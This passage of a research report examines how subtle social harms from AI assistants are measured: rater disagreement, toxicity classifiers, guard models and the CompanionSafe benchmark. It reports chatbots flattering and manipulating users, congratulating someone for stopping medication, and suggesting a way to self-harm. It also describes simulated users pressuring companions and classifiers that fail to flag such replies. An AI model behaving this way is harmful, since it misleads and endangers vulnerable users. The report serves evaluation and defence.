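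Raters also bring their own experience to their judgments. In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, Kumar, Kelley and colleagues (2021) asked 17,280 people in the United States to each rate 20 comments from Twitter, Reddit or 4chan on a five-point scale from "not at all toxic" to "extremely toxic". Five people rated each of the 107,620 comments, and all five gave the same rating to only 15%. This figure overstates how much people disagree in general, because the researchers favored comments likely to divide people and counted a one-point difference as disagreement.

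Raters agreed even less on what was wrong with a comment. When all five thought a comment was toxic, they chose the same set of reasons (such as insult, threat or profanity) only 0.4% of the time. The median kappa for reasons was 0.10. These categories are mostly for open abuse, and people probably agree no better on whether a polite reply was condescending, guilt-tripping or just clumsy.

The researchers then estimated how each trait changed the odds that someone would call a comment at least moderately toxic, holding the other traits constant:

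| Rater | Odds compared with others |
|---|---|
| Religion is very important to them (compared with not important) | 1.84 times |
| LGBTQ+ | 1.64 times |
| Has been a target of toxic content | 1.48 times |
| Parent | 1.33 times |
| Belongs to a racial or ethnic minority | 1.13 times |
| Has seen toxic content online | 0.78 times |

If other people called a comment toxic 25% of the time, odds 1.64 times as high would mean a probability of about 35%. Men and women didn't differ significantly. Kumar and colleagues suggest that people who have been harassed may empathise with the target, while people who have only watched others being harassed may have become used to it. The survey didn't test either explanation.

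### Keeping the disagreement

Researchers commonly turn several ratings into one label by majority vote, which can hide a group's view completely. About 16% of the people in the survey were LGBTQ+. Suppose a remark offended every LGBTQ+ reader and nobody else. LGBTQ+ raters would be the majority on only about 3% of five-person panels drawn at random from the survey, so a majority vote would nearly always label the remark "not offensive".

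Zhang and Çöltekin instead try to predict how far people will disagree. One of their measures is the variance of the ratings, which shows how spread out they are. They also propose an "opposition index", which shows whether raters have split into two camps:

opposition index = 2 × min(P<sub>low</sub>, P<sub>high</sub>) × (1 − P<sub>mid</sub>)

The three Ps are the shares of raters who chose the low end, the high end and the middle of the scale, and "min" means the smaller of the low and high shares. The index is 1 if half the raters find a reply perfectly fine and half find it very condescending, and 0 if everyone finds it moderately condescending, although the average rating is the same in both cases. With 30% at each end and 40% in the middle, it is 0.36. A developer might reword a reply that everyone finds moderately condescending, but when raters are divided, it would make more sense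 to find out who is in each group.

The researchers trained models to predict disagreement from a comment's text alone, using three collections of offensive, hateful and toxic comments, one of them from Kumar and colleagues' survey. The best models' predictions correlated modestly with the actual variance, at about 0.3 to 0.45. Comments with a high opposition index were harder to predict, and the models often underestimated how divided people were. Such predictions could help a developer decide which replies to show to more raters, but they can't replace the raters. It's unclear whether they would work on polite condescension, which has fewer telltale words than a hateful comment.

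### The microaggression dispute

Psychologists have argued over similar problems with microaggressions, which are subtle, often unintended slights towards members of minorities. A standard example is a White professor's surprise that a Black student is "so articulate". Lilienfeld (2017), in *Microaggressions*, accepts that such slights exist but argues that the research on them rests on five premises with negligible support. Monnica Williams (2019), in a reply also called *Microaggressions*, defends the research. Lilienfeld (2019) answers that some of her evidence is helpful but that his main objections still stand.

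One premise of research on microaggressions is that the concept is clear enough to study. Lilienfeld calls it an open concept, meaning that its edges are blurred and its list of examples can always grow. Scientists can still study an open concept, as they once did with the gene. But he thinks that advocates can stretch this one to cover almost anything after the fact. In 2008, a voter told the presidential candidate John McCain that she couldn't trust Barack Obama because he was an Arab, and McCain answered that Obama was "a decent family man". Derald Wing Sue, the psychologist who did most to popularise the concept, called this a "major microaggression" because it implied that most Muslim men aren't. Monnica Williams replies that the term is well defined. Whoever is right, developers can avoid the problem in their own labels by deciding beforehand what counts as condescension and what doesn't,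 including near misses such as defining a term for someone who turns out to be an expert.

Researchers also assume that most or all members of a minority take these remarks badly. Lilienfeld imagines someone telling a student that she had fewer educational opportunities than most White people, so it's understandable that her first year has been hard. He asks whether the remark is a microaggression if one student might hear it as patronising and another as kind. A developer assessing an assistant's reply can record, for example, that 40% of the people it was written for found it patronising, and decide whether that is too many, without choosing between the two students.

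The premise about motives is that microaggressions express prejudice and aggression. Lilienfeld points out that someone who says anyone can succeed through hard work may be an individualist who says it to everybody. Williams says that microaggressions can be "decisively linked" to prejudice in the people who commit them. Their disagreement matters less for assistants if subtle harm doesn't require intention. The important question is then whether the assistant would have written the same thing to someone else. Researchers can't rerun a conversation with a person, but they can test an assistant by changing the user's stated race or dialect and sending the question again, as Haq and Saldías did.

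Lilienfeld's objection to relying on recipients' reports is probably his strongest. Personality can affect how people interpret an ambiguous remark, and those prone to negative emotions may see more slights. He found only one published study of whether recipients agree with each other. In it, 40 Black clients of 19 White counsellors agreed fairly well (0.76) on whether their counsellor had done certain things, such as avoiding the subject of culture. But the study didn't establish whether they agreed that these things were prejudiced or aggressive. A later critique, *Research on Microaggressions and Their Impacts Assesses Neither Microaggressions nor Their Impacts*, adds that questionnaires measure people's perceptions, and that nobody has compared those perceptions with what the alleged offenders did.

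This objection is weaker for assistants because there is a transcript. A user who says that ChatGPT told them to calm down can show the message. People may still disagree about how to interpret it, but researchers can ask the user how they took it and then show the same conversation to others.

The last premise is that microaggressions damage mental health. Many studies have found that people who report more of them are also more depressed or anxious, but depressed people may also notice more slights. Williams thinks the link is well established, while Lilienfeld accuses her of drawing causal conclusions from correlations. Researchers who study assistants can test causation more easily because they can assign replies at random, as Cheng and De Freitas and their colleagues did. So far they have mostly measured effects within minutes.

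The underlying disagreement is about whose judgment to trust. Williams argues that Lilienfeld's analysis contains biased assumptions that are common in psychology. Someone applying her argument to AI assistants might recruit raters from the groups a reply could demean and not let other people outvote them. Someone applying Lilienfeld's might use independent raters and treat a recipient's report as evidence of how the remark came across, but not as proof that it was hostile. According to The Psychologist, Lilienfeld proposed replacing "microaggression" with "perceived racial slight".

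The survey of 17,280 people doesn't show whether harassment taught its targets to recognise abuse that others miss or made them suspicious of harmless comments. Sometimes one group clearly knows more. If people who knew African American English had labelled the comments in Xu and colleagues' study, they would probably have flagged fewer of them. A sensible labelling project would recruit people who know the dialect or have the disability in question, and publish their labels separately from everyone else's.

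### What users notice

Users mostly aren't looking for faults in a reply, though everything above assumes that raters are. Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *The Siren Song of LLMs*, showed 34 people aged 18 to 29 eleven pairs of chatbot replies. In each pair, one reply was manipulative or deceptive and the other answered the same message without the manipulation. They asked whether anything in either reply felt manipulative, without saying that one was meant to be.

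Of 34 participants, 31 noticed when a chatbot slipped product recommendations into advice about sleep, and 29 noticed when one posed as a licensed counsellor. Only 19 objected to a needlessly long answer, and 17 to lavish flattery about the user's IQ. One participant said of the flattery, "I would immediately assume that the AI is right". People who rated their own knowledge of AI highly weren't clearly better at noticing these problems.

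Even these figures probably overstate what people notice in ordinary use, where nobody asks them about manipulation or shows them a better reply for comparison. The paper gives an overall recognition rate of 82.9%, which doesn't fit its statement that participants recognised about 7.5 of the 11 tactics on average, or 68%. The higher figure may include people who agreed only after the interviewer explained the tactic.

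People tended to miss manipulation when it looked like politeness. They expected a chatbot to be friendly and agree with them, so they saw no reason to question praise. Some paid more attention to the answer than to how the chatbot gave it. In 57 of the 310 cases where people recognised the manipulation, they still preferred the manipulative reply. One participant said that flattery was "manipulating you, just not in a bad way".

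### Feelings, labels and consequences

One of the scenarios was about a user who had stopped taking their medication and felt that they were on a spiritual path. The chatbot congratulated them. One participant found this "heart-warming", then read the other reply, which warned that stopping could be dangerous, and felt "deceived by the first answer". Another participant said that a chatbot's sudden personal question "crossed a line and made me uncomfortable", but didn't call it manipulative. (The same person also said that such a question could be fun if they were chatting for entertainment.)

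People can judge a reply in at least three ways: by how the recipient feels, by how observers label it, and by what later happens to the person. The congratulations might please the user even if observers label them harmful, and the consequences could be terrible if the user became ill. Conversely, ChatGPT angered the man it told to seek help, but he later thought it had done the right thing. And someone who enjoys being called a genius but doesn't believe it may come to no harm, even if many observers label the reply as flattery.

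The recipient's feelings deserve the most weight when the question is condescension, because being talked down to is bad even if nothing comes of it. They are a poorer guide to manipulation and sycophancy, which can feel pleasant. Consequences matter most for isolation and dependence, but researchers have to follow people for months to measure them. They also have to compare those people with similar people who received different replies, because friendships can fade for reasons that have nothing to do with a chatbot.

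Most studies use observers' labels because they are much cheaper and can be collected before release. But observers usually don't know the person they are judging for. Almajed and ALdayel also asked their raters whether a model's reply or a human's gave more emotional relief. The raters chose the model's reply 65.8% of the time for the milder problems, and the human's about half the time for grief and stress. Even if the raters had all agreed, the person who had just lost a parent might have chosen differently.

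## What toxicity classifiers catch and miss

People can rate a few thousand replies, but a popular assistant writes far more than that. Developers and researchers therefore often turn to toxicity classifiers, whose scores usually run from 0 to 1. A simple argument suggests that this can't work for subtle social harm:

1. Toxicity classifiers learn from comments that people have labelled rude, insulting or threatening.
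2. Subtle social harm often has none of the wording that gives such comments away.
3. Whether a remark does subtle harm depends on who is speaking to whom, and a classifier usually gets only the remark.
4. So a low toxicity score is no evidence that subtle harm is absent.

The premises mostly hold up, with some qualifications. The conclusion is a little too strong.

### How Perspective API learned what is toxic

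Perspective API, which Google's subsidiary Jigsaw launched in 2017, has been the standard toxicity classifier for most of the past decade. It is free, and *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports that it handled 500 million requests a day at its peak. News sites used it to moderate readers' comments, and researchers soon began using it on language models too.

Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and likely to make someone leave a discussion. Perspective scores insults, profanity, threats, attacks on identity and sexual content separately. These categories don't include condescension or manipulation.

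Perspective's models learned from comments that people had rated. In one collection that Jigsaw published, 3 to 10 people rated most comments, according to VentureBeat's *Jigsaw releases data set to spur development of AI*. If 7 out of 10 raters called a comment toxic, a model trained on the collection should give it a 70% likelihood of being toxic. Perspective's documentation, which a user quoted on GitHub, likewise explains that "You are an idiot" might score 0.8, meaning that 8 out of 10 people would find it toxic.

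So the score is meant to predict what share of readers would object, not how much a remark hurts. A perfect classifier would give a score of about 0.1 to a polite put-down that offends only one reader in ten, even if that reader was its target. In practice, the scores don't match these shares. Hartmann and colleagues point out that Jigsaw adjusted them to an artificial mix of comments, half of them toxic.

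The definition of toxicity is broad enough to cover condescension, since talking down to someone is disrespectful. The instructions to raters were even broader, allowing them to label a comment toxic if it was either rude or likely to drive people away. But raters don't seem to have used this freedom much.

*Six Attributes of Unhealthy Conversations* (Price, Gifford-Moore and colleagues, 2020) provides the best evidence for this. 588 crowdworkers labelled 44,355 short comments from a Canadian newspaper's website for six faults. Condescension was the most common, at 5.5% of comments, while only 2.5% were needlessly hostile. Whether raters called a comment condescending had very little to do with whether they thought it belonged in a healthy conversation. Raters like these probably won't call a comment toxic just because it is patronising.

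Price and colleagues also found that condescension was distinct from what Perspective scores as toxicity. But they tested this only on comments with at least one of the six faults, so Perspective may still score condescending comments higher than harmless ones.

The labels also depend on what raters are asked. In *Capturing Covertly Toxic Speech via Crowdsourcing* (2021), Nario, Lees and colleagues at Google and Jigsaw asked raters to distinguish open offence from hidden offence. At first, 43% failed to mark "Peter is an idiot" as openly offensive. After the researchers added two questions to make raters think about the difference, only 5% failed. The first premise is therefore true of the classifiers built so far, but a team that asked raters about condescension would get a different classifier.

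### What relying on one tool did to research

Perspective closes on 31 December 2026. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, AI has advanced and there is less demand for a separate tool of this kind. The company also says it won't help users move to another tool.

Hartmann and colleagues reviewed 241 papers that used or studied Perspective. In 83, researchers tested it or compared it with their own systems. Another 50 used it to measure online discussion, 29 to filter training data for language models, and 61 to evaluate such models. The remaining 18 were critiques.

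Some researchers used Perspective's scores to measure things it wasn't built for. In one study of tweets by members of the US Congress, its best F1 for political incivility was 0.33. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a detector finds most real cases and raises few false alarms.

Jigsaw also retrained the models without giving users a version number to cite. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues rescored a well-known set of prompts with a later version. About 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed from non-toxic to toxic, which reduced the number of toxic prompts by 49%. The ranking of 37 language models on another benchmark also changed. Anyone comparing a new model's score with an older published one could have mistaken a change in Perspective for an improvement in the model.

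Researchers could measure biases in Perspective, Jigsaw's toxicity classifier, but not explain them. Perspective gave an abusive Hindi word a toxicity score of 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97. Jigsaw hadn't documented who the raters were, so nobody outside the company could tell whether the raters, their instructions or the choice of comments had caused the gap.

Hartmann and colleagues worry most about circularity. Some developers used Perspective to filter their training data and then to grade the resulting model. Xu and colleagues had shown that filters of this kind can remove harmless text in African American English. The same arrangement should be just as bad at removing polite contempt, because Perspective will tend to miss the same kind of text when grading that it missed when filtering.

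These criticisms are partly a result of Jigsaw's openness. Jigsaw published some of its own failures, including an early model that rated "I am a gay man" as toxic. Hartmann and colleagues warn against concluding that Perspective was worse than tools nobody can inspect. They have released Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts so that researchers can keep studying it.

The closure won't solve the problem of subtle harm. Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, was trained on comments that Jigsaw released for public competitions, so it reflects much the same idea of toxicity. Its documentation warns that it scores swearing as toxic whatever the writer's tone or intention.

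### Contempt without rude words

Nario and colleagues report that Perspective gave "You are an idiot" a toxicity score of 0.98. It gave 0.282 to a remark telling an engineering student that the speaker always pictures engineers as men, and 0.191 to a racist joke. *Toxicity Score Examples*, the software company Protecto's guide to its own classifier, shows the same pattern, with "You're really dumb, aren't you?" scoring 0.96 and "You're not very good at this, are you?" scoring 0.07. Both groups chose their examples to make a point, so the examples show only that such misses happen.

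Dammu, Jung and colleagues (2024) tested this in *They are uncultured*, using text written by language models. They gave eight models the beginning of a conversation in which two colleagues discuss a job applicant, and asked them to write the rest. In half the conversations, the colleagues were White and the applicant was Black. In the other half, the colleagues were Brahmins, historically a powerful caste in India, and the applicant was a Dalit, from a group long restricted to menial work. The job was software developer, doctor, nurse or teacher. Each model wrote 30 conversations for each job in both the race and caste settings, for a total of 1,920.

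The researchers called their seven measures Covert Harms and Social Threats. The measures record whether a conversation:

- stereotypes or judges the applicant by their group (categorisation threat)
- presents the group as immoral or as rule-breakers (morality threat)
- presents the group as incompetent (competence threat)
- treats the group as a danger to the colleagues' safety, prosperity or resources (realistic threat)
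- treats the group as a danger to their values (symbolic threat)
- suggests that the group is inferior (disparagement)
- makes the applicant less likely to get the job because of their group (opportunity harm)

Three expert raters, all with experience of caste or race in the societies concerned, labelled 100 of the conversations. They agreed fairly well for such a subjective task (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.717). GPT-4 Turbo matched the experts' labels 76% to 93% of the time, depending on the measure, and then labelled the full set.

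At least one of the seven harms was detected in 69% of the conversations about caste and 48% of those about race. All six open models produced them. GPT-3.5 did so only when the subject was caste, and GPT-4 Turbo rarely did, though it was judging its own writing. All these models are now old, so the rates don't describe current ones.

The toxicity classifier Perspective mostly gave the conversations scores below 0.3, the level at which its documentation recommends human review. Detoxify's scores were close to zero. ConvoKit, a tool that rates politeness, scored the conversations as moderately to highly polite. These results seem to include the roughly 42% of conversations that were harmless, which should score low. But so few conversations scored above 0.3 that the classifiers must have missed most of the harmful ones.

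Many of these conversations, however, were openly discriminatory. In one, a character would rather not hire a Dalit because "They are untouchables, after all." Others were subtler, such as one in which a character worried that a Black developer might have trouble communicating with a mostly White team. The study is strong evidence that classifiers depend on rude words, since they failed to flag even open discrimination when the characters spoke calmly. It is only indirect evidence about condescension towards a user, because the models were writing dialogue about a third person.

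*Is AI mingling or bullying me?* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) examines Comment Robert, a chatbot run by the social network Weibo. It replies to users' posts at random without being asked. Some replies are charming, and some are so harsh that users formed a "Robert Victims Alliance" to share them. The group has more than 390,000 members. The researchers collected 3,946 usable exchanges that the group had posted during 2024 and ran Robert's replies through Perspective.

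Average Perspective scores for toxicity and insult were low. The researchers then read a sample, concentrating on cases where the user had been upset but the score was low, and found hostility that Perspective had missed. Robert repeatedly answered ordinary posts with exaggerated praise, which some people took as mockery. When one user complained that someone had confiscated their blades, Robert cheerfully suggested another object the user could use for self-harm. That reply is far more dangerous than a subtle slight, and it probably scored low because its tone was friendly.

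Chen and colleagues don't say how many low-scoring replies were hostile. Even if they did, the figure wouldn't apply to Robert's replies in general, because people post the ones that are funny or awful. Dammu and colleagues' rates are limited in a similar way, because their prompts drew attention to the applicant's race or caste, which most requests to an assistant don't do. The two studies show that classifiers can miss harm, but neither estimates how common the harm is.

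### Who is speaking to whom

Chen and colleagues could read Robert's replies alongside the post he was answering and what the user said afterwards. Perspective scores each piece of text on its own, so it doesn't take the user's complaint into account, and lavish praise appears harmless without it.

Wang and Potts built the *TalkDown* collection to test how much context matters in recognising condescension. They searched Reddit for replies that quoted part of someone's comment and used a word such as "condescending", then had crowdworkers check whether the reply was calling the quoted passage condescending. They trained two versions of BERT, a small language model that researchers often adapt for classification, to recognise the condescending passages. One version got only the quoted passage, and the other also got the text before it.

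Wang and Potts report macro-F1, which averages the F1 for condescending passages and the F1 for all the others. Adding context raised the score from 0.650 to 0.684 in a test with 20 ordinary passages for each condescending one, and from 0.640 to 0.654 in a test with equal numbers of each. They call the models with context "far superior", which seems too strong for a gain of one to three points.

But their "context" was only the earlier part of the same comment. It left out any information about the two people, and it left out the message the writer was answering, which is also what was missing in the baker's case. So the small gain doesn't show that the relationship between speaker and listener is unimportant, because the experiment didn't include it.

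Price and colleagues' raters also saw each comment alone, but they agreed on condescension more often than chance would predict. Readers can therefore recognize some condescension with little context, as in "Let me put this in terms you'll understand." The third premise is true of the reply to the baker but not of every condescending remark.

### Detectors built for the purpose

If some condescension shows in the text, a classifier trained to find it should do so better than one trained on insults. Several teams have trained such classifiers, and some report AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen harmful comment higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

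| Detector | Text it was tested on | Measure | Score | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price and colleagues | Newspaper readers' comments | AUC | 0.78 | 0.72 for one human rater |
| Wang and Potts | Reddit comments | Macro-F1 | 0.684 | 0.488 for never flagging anything |
| Nario and colleagues | Readers' comments with low Perspective scores | AUC | 0.59 | 0.52 for a toxicity model |
| Xiang and colleagues | News articles about vulnerable groups | F1 | 0.528 | 0 for never flagging anything |

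The best reason for optimism is Price and colleagues' detector, which predicted the other raters' verdict on whether a comment was condescending better than a single human rater did. The detector had an advantage because it had learned from thousands of the raters' earlier answers, while each person had only their own opinion. Still, the result shows that a small model from 2018 can detect much of what people mean by condescension in a newspaper's comment section.

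Nario and colleagues' result is much worse, but their test was harder. They chose comments that someone had marked as an attack on a group but that Perspective had scored low, which excluded the easy cases. They also looked at more than condescension. Raters most often attributed the hidden offence to humour or to disguised spelling and code words. On a set of social media posts about minorities, the same detector reached an AUC of 0.78, compared with 0.67 for the toxicity model.

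More training data hardly helped with hidden toxicity. *A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) describes a model trained on 38 million labelled comments. Its AUC was 0.977 for ordinary toxicity in English but at best 0.607 on Nario and colleagues' hidden toxicity task, even after extra training on that task. The labels may be part of the problem, since no detector can closely match raters' verdicts if the raters themselves are unsure.

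*Don't Patronize Me!* is a collection of 10,469 passages from news articles about groups such as refugees and homeless people. It became the basis of a 2022 competition at SemEval, a yearly set of shared tasks for language researchers. Teams had to spot patronising passages and sort them into seven kinds, such as offering a shallow solution or praising the beauty of hardship.

Xiang and colleagues trained BERT on this collection. In a test with 105 patronising passages, the model found 52 and wrongly flagged about 40 others. Its accuracy was about 91%, but a program that never flagged anything would have scored 90%. The model seems to have relied partly on emotive words, since it flagged a plain report of a "crippling" drought but missed a passage that compared homeless children to refugees in their own country. The paper's title mentions Mandarin, but the scores are only for English.

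### How much a low score tells you

A low score from a toxicity classifier can be evidence that a reply contains no subtle harm, but this evidence is usually very weak. A low score is informative only if harmless replies are more likely than harmful ones to get it. Nario and colleagues' toxicity model barely distinguished harmful from harmless newspaper comments, with an AUC of 0.52 (0.5 is chance). It did somewhat better on social media posts, with an AUC of 0.67.

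Suppose that 100 of an assistant's 10,000 replies are condescending, and that a toxicity classifier gives low scores to 97 of them and to 9,801 of the other 9,900. A reply picked at random has a 1% chance of being condescending. A reply with a low score has a 0.98% chance (97 in 9,898), so a low score is almost no evidence that a reply isn't condescending. These numbers are invented, but the result will be similar for any classifier that gives low scores to nearly all polite text, whether or not it is condescending.

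A detector built to find condescension would help more. If Xiang and colleagues' detector worked as well on these replies as it did on news articles, the chance that an unflagged reply was condescending would fall to about 0.5%. But only about one in ten of the replies it flagged would be condescending, because harmless replies are much more common. A developer could use it to choose replies for people to read, but would be unwise to let it block any.

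A low score from a good toxicity classifier is still fairly strong evidence that a reply contains no slurs or crude insults. But it is a mistake to report a low average score as though it covered everything that might hurt a user.

### Why these detectors may not work on assistants

The detectors in the table were trained on text by newspaper readers, Reddit users and journalists, who talk down to people in different ways from an assistant. Price and colleagues told their raters that a condescending comment usually implies that the other person shouldn't be taken seriously. ChatGPT did the opposite when it told people to take a breath, because it took them far too seriously. A detector trained to recognise sneering may miss this kind of soothing.

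News articles are also a poor match because the passages in *Don't Patronize Me!* mostly express pity for people who aren't being spoken to. In one, a businessman asks families with money to spare to "adopt poor families". Some of the seven kinds still apply to assistants, such as "shallow solution", which fits the chatbot that told a disabled user to take a walk outside. But a detector that reacts to sympathetic language about hardship could also flag an assistant for answering a grieving person kindly.

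Wang and Potts found their condescending examples by looking for complaints about condescension. Reddit users often complain in public, but someone who feels patronised by an assistant may just close the window. Their model also found one of the highest rates of condescension in a joke forum, possibly because it misclassified sarcasm as condescension. It might also flag an assistant that had agreed to roast a dating profile.

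Long responses are also a problem. Price and colleagues used comments of at most 250 characters. According to Hartmann and colleagues, Perspective processes only the first 501 characters of any text, a limit its published documentation doesn't mention. Assistants' responses are often several times longer, so Perspective would miss a patronising sentence near the end.

A better detector would need examples of assistants' replies together with the messages they answered, labelled by people similar to the users. Collecting these labels is feasible, since Price and colleagues collected 244,468 judgements at 12 or 13 seconds each, or about 850 hours of work. Reading whole exchanges would take longer, and raters would still disagree about many exchanges. But a detector trained this way might take into account what the user had asked for, such as the baker's request for a letter.

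## Guard models and language models as judges

Unlike most toxicity classifiers, guard models and language-model judges can read a whole exchange, so they could in principle detect, for example, that a baker never got the letter she asked for. In practice, they mostly detect the problems their developers specified.

### What the hazard lists cover

Most guard models come with a fixed list of hazards. According to Microsoft's *Llama Guard 3 8B* and NVIDIA's *llama-guard-4-12b*, the last two versions of Meta's Llama Guard cover the same 14 hazards: violent crimes, non-violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, defamation, specialised advice, privacy, intellectual property, indiscriminate weapons, hate, suicide and self-harm, sexual content, elections, and misuse of tools that run computer code. The first 13 come from MLCommons, an industry group that develops tests for AI.

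Other guard models use similar lists. *DuoGuard* has 12 categories, mostly the same ones. GA Guard, from the company General Analysis, has seven, including "Hate & Abuse", which covers harassment, slurs, dehumanisation and abusive language. According to Featherless' *Breeze-Guard-26* (2026), MediaTek's Breeze Guard 26 does cover political manipulation, as one of six kinds of risk specific to Taiwan, but it checks what users ask for, not how an assistant treats them.

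Going by these names and short descriptions, the lists cover very little subtle social harm:

| Behaviour | Nearest category | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Condescension | Hate & Abuse (GA Guard) | Polite belittling |
| Exclusion | Hate | Wrong assumptions, such as giving a bride a husband |
| Divisive framing | Hate, defamation | "She doesn't value you" |
| Manipulation, including guilt-tripping | Political manipulation (Breeze Guard) | Anything an assistant does to its user |
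| Sycophancy | None | Everything |

In the Raine case, the suicide and self-harm category would probably cover the alleged message that discouraged Adam from leaving a sign his family might notice, but not the alleged message about his brother.

Developers have a good reason to leave condescension off these lists. Many block whatever a guard model labels unsafe, and users would rather get a slightly patronising answer than none.

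Some newer guard models have no fixed list of categories. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* and Mistral AI's description of Shieldstral, both models apply a policy the developer writes in plain language. OpenAI recommends its model for nuanced subjects that smaller classifiers handle badly. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* says developers can also rewrite the descriptions of Llama Guard's categories. So a developer could add "talks down to the user" in a few minutes, but the model might not recognise the behaviour.

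In *Detecting and Preventing Harmful Behaviors in AI Companions*, Ben-Zion, Raffelhüschen and colleagues (2025) had five models answer 100 invented messages, most of them the kind people send to companions, and checked the replies for faults such as guilt tactics and discouraging human relationships. A team member with experience as a psychotherapist judged 64 of the 498 usable replies inappropriate. Llama Guard 4 caught none of the 64, even with instructions written for the task. SHIELD, the researchers' system for giving such instructions to a general language model, caught 59%. The comparison is a little unfair to Llama Guard, because the instructions asked for a written warning and Llama Guard normally produces only a label.

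### A list of harms from Replika chats

A better list needs examples of what AI companions do to people. In *The Dark Side of AI Companionship*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) collected 35,390 posts and conversation excerpts that 10,149 Replika users shared on Reddit between 2017 and 2023. They sorted the harmful ones into 13 kinds of behaviour. Nine are mostly familiar from other lists, such as sexual misconduct, verbal abuse, misinformation and encouraging self-harm. They call the other four relational transgressions, because they break the rules people expect a friend or partner to follow.

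| Behaviour | Meaning | Example | Share of harmful excerpts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disregard | Ignoring or dismissing the user's feelings or needs | Replying to news that a user's daughter was bullied with a remark about Monday | 13.2% |
| Control | Openly giving orders or asserting dominance | Telling a user to leave work early to spend more time with it | 6.2% |
| Manipulation | Covertly steering the user, for example by emotional blackmail | Asking for a necklace that the user has to buy | 3.5% |
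| Infidelity | Behaving as if cheating on the user | Confessing a crush on someone else | 3% |

These are proportions of about 10,300 harmful excerpts, not of all conversations with Replika, and users choose to post conversations that are funny, touching or upsetting.

GPT-4o did most of the labelling. Two researchers first read 2,000 randomly chosen excerpts and found harm in 454, or about 23%. GPT-4o's labels agreed with theirs fairly well on those excerpts (a kappa of 0.66), but it probably labelled too many excerpts harmful overall, because the figure for the whole collection was 29%.

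The list from Zhang and colleagues comes much closer to covering subtle social harm than Llama Guard's does, but it still has gaps. "Verbal abuse" includes belittling only when the language is openly hostile. "Disregard" would fit a companion that dismisses a user's grief, but it hardly fits a reply that is far too attentive, like ChatGPT telling calm people to take a breath. No category covers telling a man that his sister is toxic, unless that counts as manipulation.

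### Pressing a companion for seven turns

Liao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CompanionSafe*, turned these 13 behaviours into a test, with hate speech in place of the original category for biased opinions. They built it almost entirely with language models:

1. Claude Opus 5 divided the behaviours into 135 specific faults, such as dismissing a user's feelings as trivial.
2. GPT-4o wrote 100 invented users for each behaviour, each with a matching companion and a scene meant to bring out one of the faults. This made 1,300 settings.
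3. Gemini 3.8 Flash played the user, and each of ten models played the companion, in separate dialogues of one, three, five and seven turns.
4. Claude Sonnet 5 read each dialogue and labelled it unsafe if any of the companion's replies showed the fault in question.

The table gives the percentage of dialogues that were unsafe.

| Model playing the companion | 1 turn | 3 turns | 5 turns | 7 turns |
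|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.2 | 3.5 | 5.1 | 5.4 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.5 | 7.0 | 8.2 | 8.1 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 3.7 | 8.4 | 10.1 | 9.6 |
| MiMo V2.6 Pro | 2.7 | 6.9 | 8.4 | 9.9 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 2.6 | 10.3 | 14.8 | 18.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 9.0 | 20.1 | 27.4 | 32.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 12.0 | 25.6 | 32.8 | 39.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 16.9 | 35.1 | 44.1 | 49.8 |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Lite | 23.2 | 39.7 | 48.6 | 51.1 |
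| Qwen3-32B | 23.0 | 40.5 | 51.3 | 57.9 |
| **Average** | **9.8** | **19.7** | **25.1** | **28.1** |

The average rose from 9.80% at one turn to 28.14% at seven. A longer dialogue gives companions more chances to fail, so this rise doesn't by itself show that they behave worse as a conversation goes on. About 5.6% of the seven-turn dialogues first went wrong at each of the second and third replies, compared with only about 2.2% at each of the sixth and seventh. These figures assume that the judge always quoted the earliest bad reply, which it may not have done. A test of first replies misses many failures, since 84% of the seven-turn dialogues that ended up unsafe were still safe after one reply.

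These figures are useful for comparing how well models hold out under pressure, but they can't show how often a real user would meet unsafe behaviour. Liao and colleagues instructed the simulated user to "keep advancing the pressure" whenever the companion reassured it or tried to calm things down. They also tried four models in the role of the user and chose the one that provoked the most failures. In a trial with 130 of the settings and three companions, 18.65% of dialogues were unsafe when Gemini 3.8 Flash played the user, compared with 5.13% when GPT-4o mini did.

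The paper also reports that the five safest models were unsafe more often on relational transgressions (9.54% on average) than on the other nine behaviours (6.37%). Infidelity accounts for nearly all of that difference. Those models averaged about 18.6% on infidelity and about 6.5% across disregard, control and manipulation.

Infidelity is also the least convincing harm of the four. In one dialogue, the simulated user demands that Morgan, a companion played by GPT-4o mini, say honestly what she feels for a neighbour. Morgan first promises that nothing has changed, then admits under questioning that she is drawn to the neighbour. The judge labelled this unsafe. The admission might hurt someone who thinks of Morgan as a partner, but someone writing a romance might have been disappointed by any other answer.

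### A guard trained on those failures

Liao and colleagues then used the unsafe dialogues to train a guard model, CompanionGuard. They cut each dialogue off just after the first bad reply to make an unsafe example, and just before it to make a safe one. This taught the model to find where a conversation becomes unsafe. They trained Llama Guard 3 on 16,846 of these examples and kept 857 for testing.

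CompanionGuard labelled each example as safe or as one of the 13 harms, and its macro-F1 over those 14 labels was 68.31 out of 100. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-20B, given the same definitions in its instructions, scored 30.95 points lower. The next table gives F1 scores for the three behaviours closest to subtle social harm. Rows two to four show general language models prompted to act as judges.

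| Detector | Disregard | Control | Manipulation | All 14 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CompanionGuard | 24 | 78 | 46 | 68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 8 | 57 | 34 | 57 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 13 | 64 | 36 | 56 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0 | 69 | 30 | 51 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20B | 0 | 23 | 0 | 37 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Qwen3Guard | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

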